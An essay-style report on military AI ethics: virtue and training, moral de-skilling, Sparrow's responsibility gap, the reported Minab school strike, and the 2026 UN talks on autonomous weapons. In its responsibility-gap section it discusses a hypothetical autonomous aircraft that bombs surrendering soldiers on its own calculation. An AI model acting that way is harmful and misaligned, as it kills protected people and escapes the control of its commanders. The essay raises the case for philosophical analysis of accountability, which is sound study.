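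In their 2024 chapter, Reichberg and Syse call for rigorous testing early in a system's design, and later for feedback during military training so that engineers can modify the system in light of users' experience. They apply virtue ethics to the interaction of designers, machines and users, whereas the earlier work focused on soldiers.

Rebera and Wood add some intellectual virtues suited to the problem. Soldiers need to stay alert to the limits of their tools and to balance humility with independence of mind. They may also have to correct a tendency to trust data from an algorithm too much and the word of a comrade too little, especially when the comrade is junior. A commander could act on this, for instance, by listening to a private who saw children in the yard before looking at the machine's confidence score.

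Whether armies can teach such things is less certain. In the *Journal of Character & Leadership Development*, Kuennen (2023) urges the US Department of Defense to go beyond technical literacy and develop the character of operators who depend on AI. Kuennen's methods include critical dialogue, reminders of ethical principles, and practice with AI in complex circumstances, starting before officers are commissioned. But Rebera and Wood cite the military ethicist Paul Robinson's judgment that military educators tend to be poor at instilling practical wisdom. If he is right, armies tend to be bad at the training Syse's approach relies on.

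### Does AI wear moral skill away?

Training would also have to make up for practice that AI takes away. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised this worry about moral de-skilling in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). She argues that people acquire moral skill by exercising it, so soldiers who no longer face decisions in war will not develop the judgment those decisions need. In a later version of the argument, she holds that neither a classroom nor a simulator can replace the experience. She asks what wisdom a future supervisor of autonomous weapons could offer the machines without that experience.

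There is little evidence for or against this. Vallor's case, as her critics present it, is an argument about how people become virtuous. The critics respond with arguments of their own and with individual episodes, but none of them measures soldiers' moral judgment before and after their units adopt the technology.

In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford theologian Nigel Biggar (2023) doubts that distance weakens virtue. He points out that armies have never required physical courage of everyone who contributes to a war. A drone pilot is safer than a pilot in a cockpit, so pain, fear and anger are less likely to distort the drone pilot's judgment. Cameras can also show the target's face, which may make the pilot more reluctant to kill. Remote pilots develop prudence as they gain experience of making decisions, so they are "differently skilled, not de-skilled".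 Biggar agrees with Syse that weapons themselves lack prudence, and warns that commanders tend to play down the risks of new technology.

Rebera and Wood describe how Ukrainian drone pilots in 2023 hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he came out and raised his hands. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred and ordered his capture, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian positions. The pilot who first made contact said afterwards, "I still felt sorry for him." The case counters Robert Sparrow's doubt that a screen can convey enough of a person's humanity for genuine mercy.

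The surrender shows that mercy through a screen is possible, but one case cannot show how common it is. Ukraine is also not an ideal test of killing from a safe distance because, as Rebera and Wood themselves note, Ukrainian drone pilots work close enough to the front to be in near constant lethal danger.

The replies by Biggar and by Rebera and Wood share a bigger gap, which is that their examples involve people who still make the decisions. Anitin's captors were far from him but decided what to do, and Biggar's pilots become prudent by making decisions. Delegation can take the decision away from the pilot, and an operator who spends three years approving a program's choices may gain little experience of choosing. Both replies weaken the claim that remoteness ruins character, but they do less to answer the worry Reichberg and Syse expressed in 2021, that soldiers might hand their virtues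 over to AI systems and so lose them.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects to Vallor on other grounds. If only war could teach military virtue, civilians would have no basis for judging what armies do, and most soldiers would see too little combat to form any habits. Both discuss Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Vallor treats him as a model of military virtue, while Hovd points to influences from before the war: a family that denounced racism, the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal church. If military courage is courage applied to war, a decent person can have much of it before going to war. This helps Syse's programme, because training does not have to create moral judgment from nothing.

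But Hovd expects de-skilling to come from changes in the institution. A basketball player can lose an advantage when the league changes its rules, even though the player's body and training stay the same. Similarly, a technology can change what an army can do so much that its members' old moral sense no longer fits. Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Air strikes by drone cost less, needed fewer personnel and carried less political risk, so many more became possible. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that nothing about the technology itself violated the laws of war. Hovd thinks this argument leaves out scale, including what it meant for civilians to live with armed aircraft constantly overhead. A drone operator could judge each strike carefully and still have no view of the campaign as a whole.

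Hovd therefore thinks de-skilling is more likely among military leaders than among ordinary operators. This argument also rests on examples, but it fits Syse's account of the Second World War, in which control failed far above the level of individual bomber crews. It also suggests that the people who most need Syse and Cook's storytellers are the politicians and senior commanders who decide how many strikes there will be. Syse and Cook include both groups in the audience.

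## Who is responsible, and should autonomous weapons be banned?

Control of an AI system can fail because of its operators, the engineers who test it, or the politicians who decide how many strikes there will be. If the wrong people die as a result, it may be hard to say who is responsible. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with autonomous weapons, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

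### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have already made clear that they are surrendering. The aircraft has not broken down. It attacks for reasons of its own, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors could charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow goes through the candidates for blame when the pilot is a machine:

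1. The programmers may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A system that learns will also do things its makers could not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
2. The commander who sent the aircraft took a risk. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less its choice belongs to the commander.
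3. The machine cannot take the blame either, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and a machine does not suffer.

This is the responsibility gap. Sparrow adds the premise that, in a just war, an army may kill only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths. He thinks combatants owe their enemies at least that much. It follows that using such weapons is wrong even if they rarely make mistakes.

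He compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to control everything they do but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison shows that the argument depends on a machine independent enough to break the link between the commander and the killing, but not developed enough to bear the blame itself. Weapons in use today are probably not that independent. In August 2026 Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* reported that nobody had confirmed a weapon that picks out and attacks people with no human involved. But Ukraine's armed forces believe that Russia uses attack drones that operate on their own as they near the target, and Ukrainian experts examined the wreck of one that had killed three people at a petrol station. If they are right, the drone made the last decision, but a person had launched it towards that place.

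### The reply that AI is only a tool

Reichberg and Syse assume that AI is only a tool, so responsibility always goes back to people and no officer can blame the computer.

But Sparrow had already ruled out blaming the machine. He still had to decide whether any of the people involved deserve blame, and tracing causes doesn't settle that. Suppose a company tests a targeting program thoroughly in open desert and tells its customer so. Two years later, a commander who has never seen the test report uses it over a town, where it mistakes a wedding convoy for a military one and attacks it. The company, the buyers, the commander and the operator all helped to cause the deaths. But people usually deserve blame only if they could have foreseen the harm and had a real chance to prevent it, and each of them could say that someone else was better placed to do so.

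Someone who holds the tool view can answer this by looking at decisions made before the attack. Somebody should have passed the test report on, and the commander should have asked for it. Syse and Cook's demand that commanders know their systems supports this answer. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing where it is reliable has risked civilians' lives and deserves blame for that, whatever the machine does next. Much of the supposed responsibility gap would then be ordinary negligence.

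That still leaves cases in which everyone was careful and the machine failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Similarly, when a shell with a hidden flaw lands on a house, people call it an accident. Sparrow's argument depends on a moral difference between a shell that drifts onto a house and a machine that selects it. Reichberg and Syse could deny that there is one, because in their view agency requires self-awareness and the ability to set one's own goals. Yet a machine that lacks both, and is therefore only a tool, could still behave in ways its commander cannot predict, and that unpredictability weakens the case for blaming the commander.

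The opposite danger is that a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". An army could satisfy the demand for a responsible human by naming the most junior person at the screen.

### The strike on the school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). A strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

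The software's part in the strike is in dispute. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

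If that is right, Minab is not an example of Sparrow's gap in the strict sense, because no machine chose to attack on its own. It is a better test of what Reichberg and Syse assume. Tracing the causes leads to plenty of people, and each reported explanation leads to different ones:

- If the intelligence was out of date, the people who maintained it and the people who approved the target without a fresh check would have to explain why.
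- If officers received warnings and ignored them, they are the easiest to blame, because they had reason to know better.
- Over-reliance on AI would point higher up, to the commanders who set the pace. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel and prepare targets in advance, so this does not mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to decide, but somebody chose that tempo.
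- Palantir and Anthropic could answer for faults they knew about and did not disclose. It would be harder to hold them responsible for stale data that somebody else had supplied.

All of these could be true together. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can say that humans were responsible but not which ones, and that is of little use to the families. To identify those responsible, investigators need to know who saw the nomination, what the screen showed them, how long they had and who had raised doubts. A duty to keep such records would do more to close the responsibility gap in cases like this one than any theory of machine agency.

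Even with good records, there may be no one to convict. War crimes law generally punishes people for what they did knowingly or intentionally, so honest mistakes often go unpunished even when no computer is involved. A state is still responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, and can owe compensation, even if no court finds an individual guilty. Sparrow would probably not think that is enough, because he wants there to be a person who can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

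### What people mean by a ban

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the Minab strike if an officer approved it. But people use "ban" for very different proposals, and some of the disagreement comes from mixing them up. One proposal would forbid all AI in war, and another would forbid only fully autonomous weapons. Diplomats mostly discuss a two-tier approach. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 42 countries, describes this as prohibiting some types of autonomous weapon and restricting the design and use of others.

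| System | Ban on all AI in war | Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Mix of prohibitions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that uses AI to clear mines | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's defences that fire at incoming missiles while the crew watches | Forbidden | Depends on the definition | Allowed within limits |
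| Drone that finds and attacks people by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden in most versions |

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has proposed what a mixed treaty should ban. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, he wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, and systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The words "in practice" could bring the Harpy under the ban, because it is designed to destroy radar installations but people may be working inside them.

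Syse rejects only a total ban on AI in warfare. In his 2023 chapter for NTVA, he writes that very few experts in international law would see much merit in such a ban, and that it looks wholly unrealistic. He also thinks it would give up real benefits, because AI can take over dull, dirty and dangerous work, most clearly mine clearance and reconnaissance, and may make targeting more precise. These are good reasons to keep AI in armies, but they are not reasons to reject the campaigners' call for a ban on autonomous weapons, because a treaty could outlaw drones that hunt people and still allow mine-clearing robots.

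Syse's two fears about control, from the same chapter, have different implications for a treaty. The fear of giving a system too much power supports legal limits on what commanders may delegate. Hostile interference is harder to address by banning a category of weapon, because it can also affect systems that humans supervise. It calls for security standards and testing for both kinds of system. The worst outcome he considers is the launch of a weapon of mass destruction by mistake.

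Syse wants strict and predictable regulation of types of weapon. One reason he gives, which people often overlook, is that a side that can show it followed the rules will find it easier to rebuild trust with its enemy after the war. He does not say which autonomous weapons the law should forbid. He supports the ban on cluster munitions, so he has no general objection to outlawing a type of weapon. In January 2016 he joined a panel in Oslo on whether to ban autonomous weapons pre-emptively, but his participation does not show whether he supports such a ban.

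Syse's view on autonomous weapons has to be inferred, and the mixed approach fits his work best. He and Cook accept Aegis in its autonomous mode, which a broadly worded ban might forbid. But the argument from prudence is a reason to keep machines from choosing human targets in places that are hard to interpret. Syse and Cook would probably disagree with Türk's demand that humans understand the system, since they would settle for predictable behaviour.

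### The case for a ban on autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch turned the responsibility gap into a legal argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. A commander who deliberately used a robot to massacre civilians would be guilty of a crime, but it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for an attack that nobody intended. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit robots, because a robot cannot form the intent that a crime requires and the commander cannot punish it. Suing the manufacturer would also be difficult, partly because American law protects military contractors from many such claims. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons.

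The legal analysis is stronger than the argument for a ban based on it. If existing law would let reckless commanders escape liability, states could make reckless use of an autonomous weapon a crime. They could also require each army to name the officer responsible for a system before deploying it. These reforms would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never make the decision, but that objection is separate from the one about accountability.

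Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, argues for preventive governance, in which states agree on common rules before a new weapon spreads and upsets international security. Norwegian academics appealed for a ban in 2019. Campaigners often cite the blinding laser as a precedent, since states outlawed it in 1995 before armies had used it in battle. Autonomy is harder to ban because engineers can add it to many kinds of weapon and armies want it badly, whereas a blinding laser is one kind of device with limited military value.

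Acting early has become more urgent, and perhaps harder. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. That is a reason to want rules soon, but it also means that a treaty between states would not stop everyone.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its case on principle. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology cannot fix this. Her view is close to the argument from dignity, which Reichberg and Syse find weaker than its supporters do. But Hinds also said, and Syse agrees, that the commander remains accountable for a lawful use of force, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. A person can therefore deny that there is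 a responsibility gap and still want a ban.

The main practical objection to a ban is that it would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, and an army could change this with a software update in the middle of a war. Logs of each attack would help, but few armies would want to show them to an enemy. A ban could also lead to more civilian deaths if Arkin is right that machines can comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. Arkin has favoured a moratorium, which would end if the machines met that standard. For a weapon that attacks people by itself, a moratorium seems a more sensible response than a ban to uncertainty about performance, though it will not persuade anyone who, like Hinds, thinks performance is irrelevant.

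### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and developed a draft. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Edwards reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument.

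Peru's ambassador had proposed negotiations on a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But CCW decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

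Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the draft changed through the last night. The majority gave up the word "protocol" and then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer included them.

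The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with that wording. A group of experts will report back in 2028, and the instrument may or may not be binding. Russia and the United States were reluctant, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

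The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the matter to the UN Security Council on 24 November. She argued that no weapon or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). As of early December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and no agreed mandate to negotiate a binding one, but the ordinary laws of war still apply to anyone who uses these weapons.

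Norway has supported the mixed approach for several years. In 2023 it told the UN that weapons with autonomous functions must remain under meaningful human control, and it co-sponsored an Austrian resolution on them. It later told the CCW experts that the elements they recommended should also be suitable for a binding instrument. In 2025 Norway called the Dutch draft a sufficient basis and said the review conference should move states towards negotiations, but did not insist that the result be binding. Norway was not among the seven states that formally proposed negotiating a protocol during 2027. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

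Løvold thinks that states serious about the problem will now have to go outside the CCW. Norway did this when the CCW could not agree to ban cluster munitions, starting a separate process that produced a treaty in 2008. The United States and Russia never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could introduce real prohibitions much sooner than 2028, but it would probably not bind the countries that blocked the talks in Geneva.
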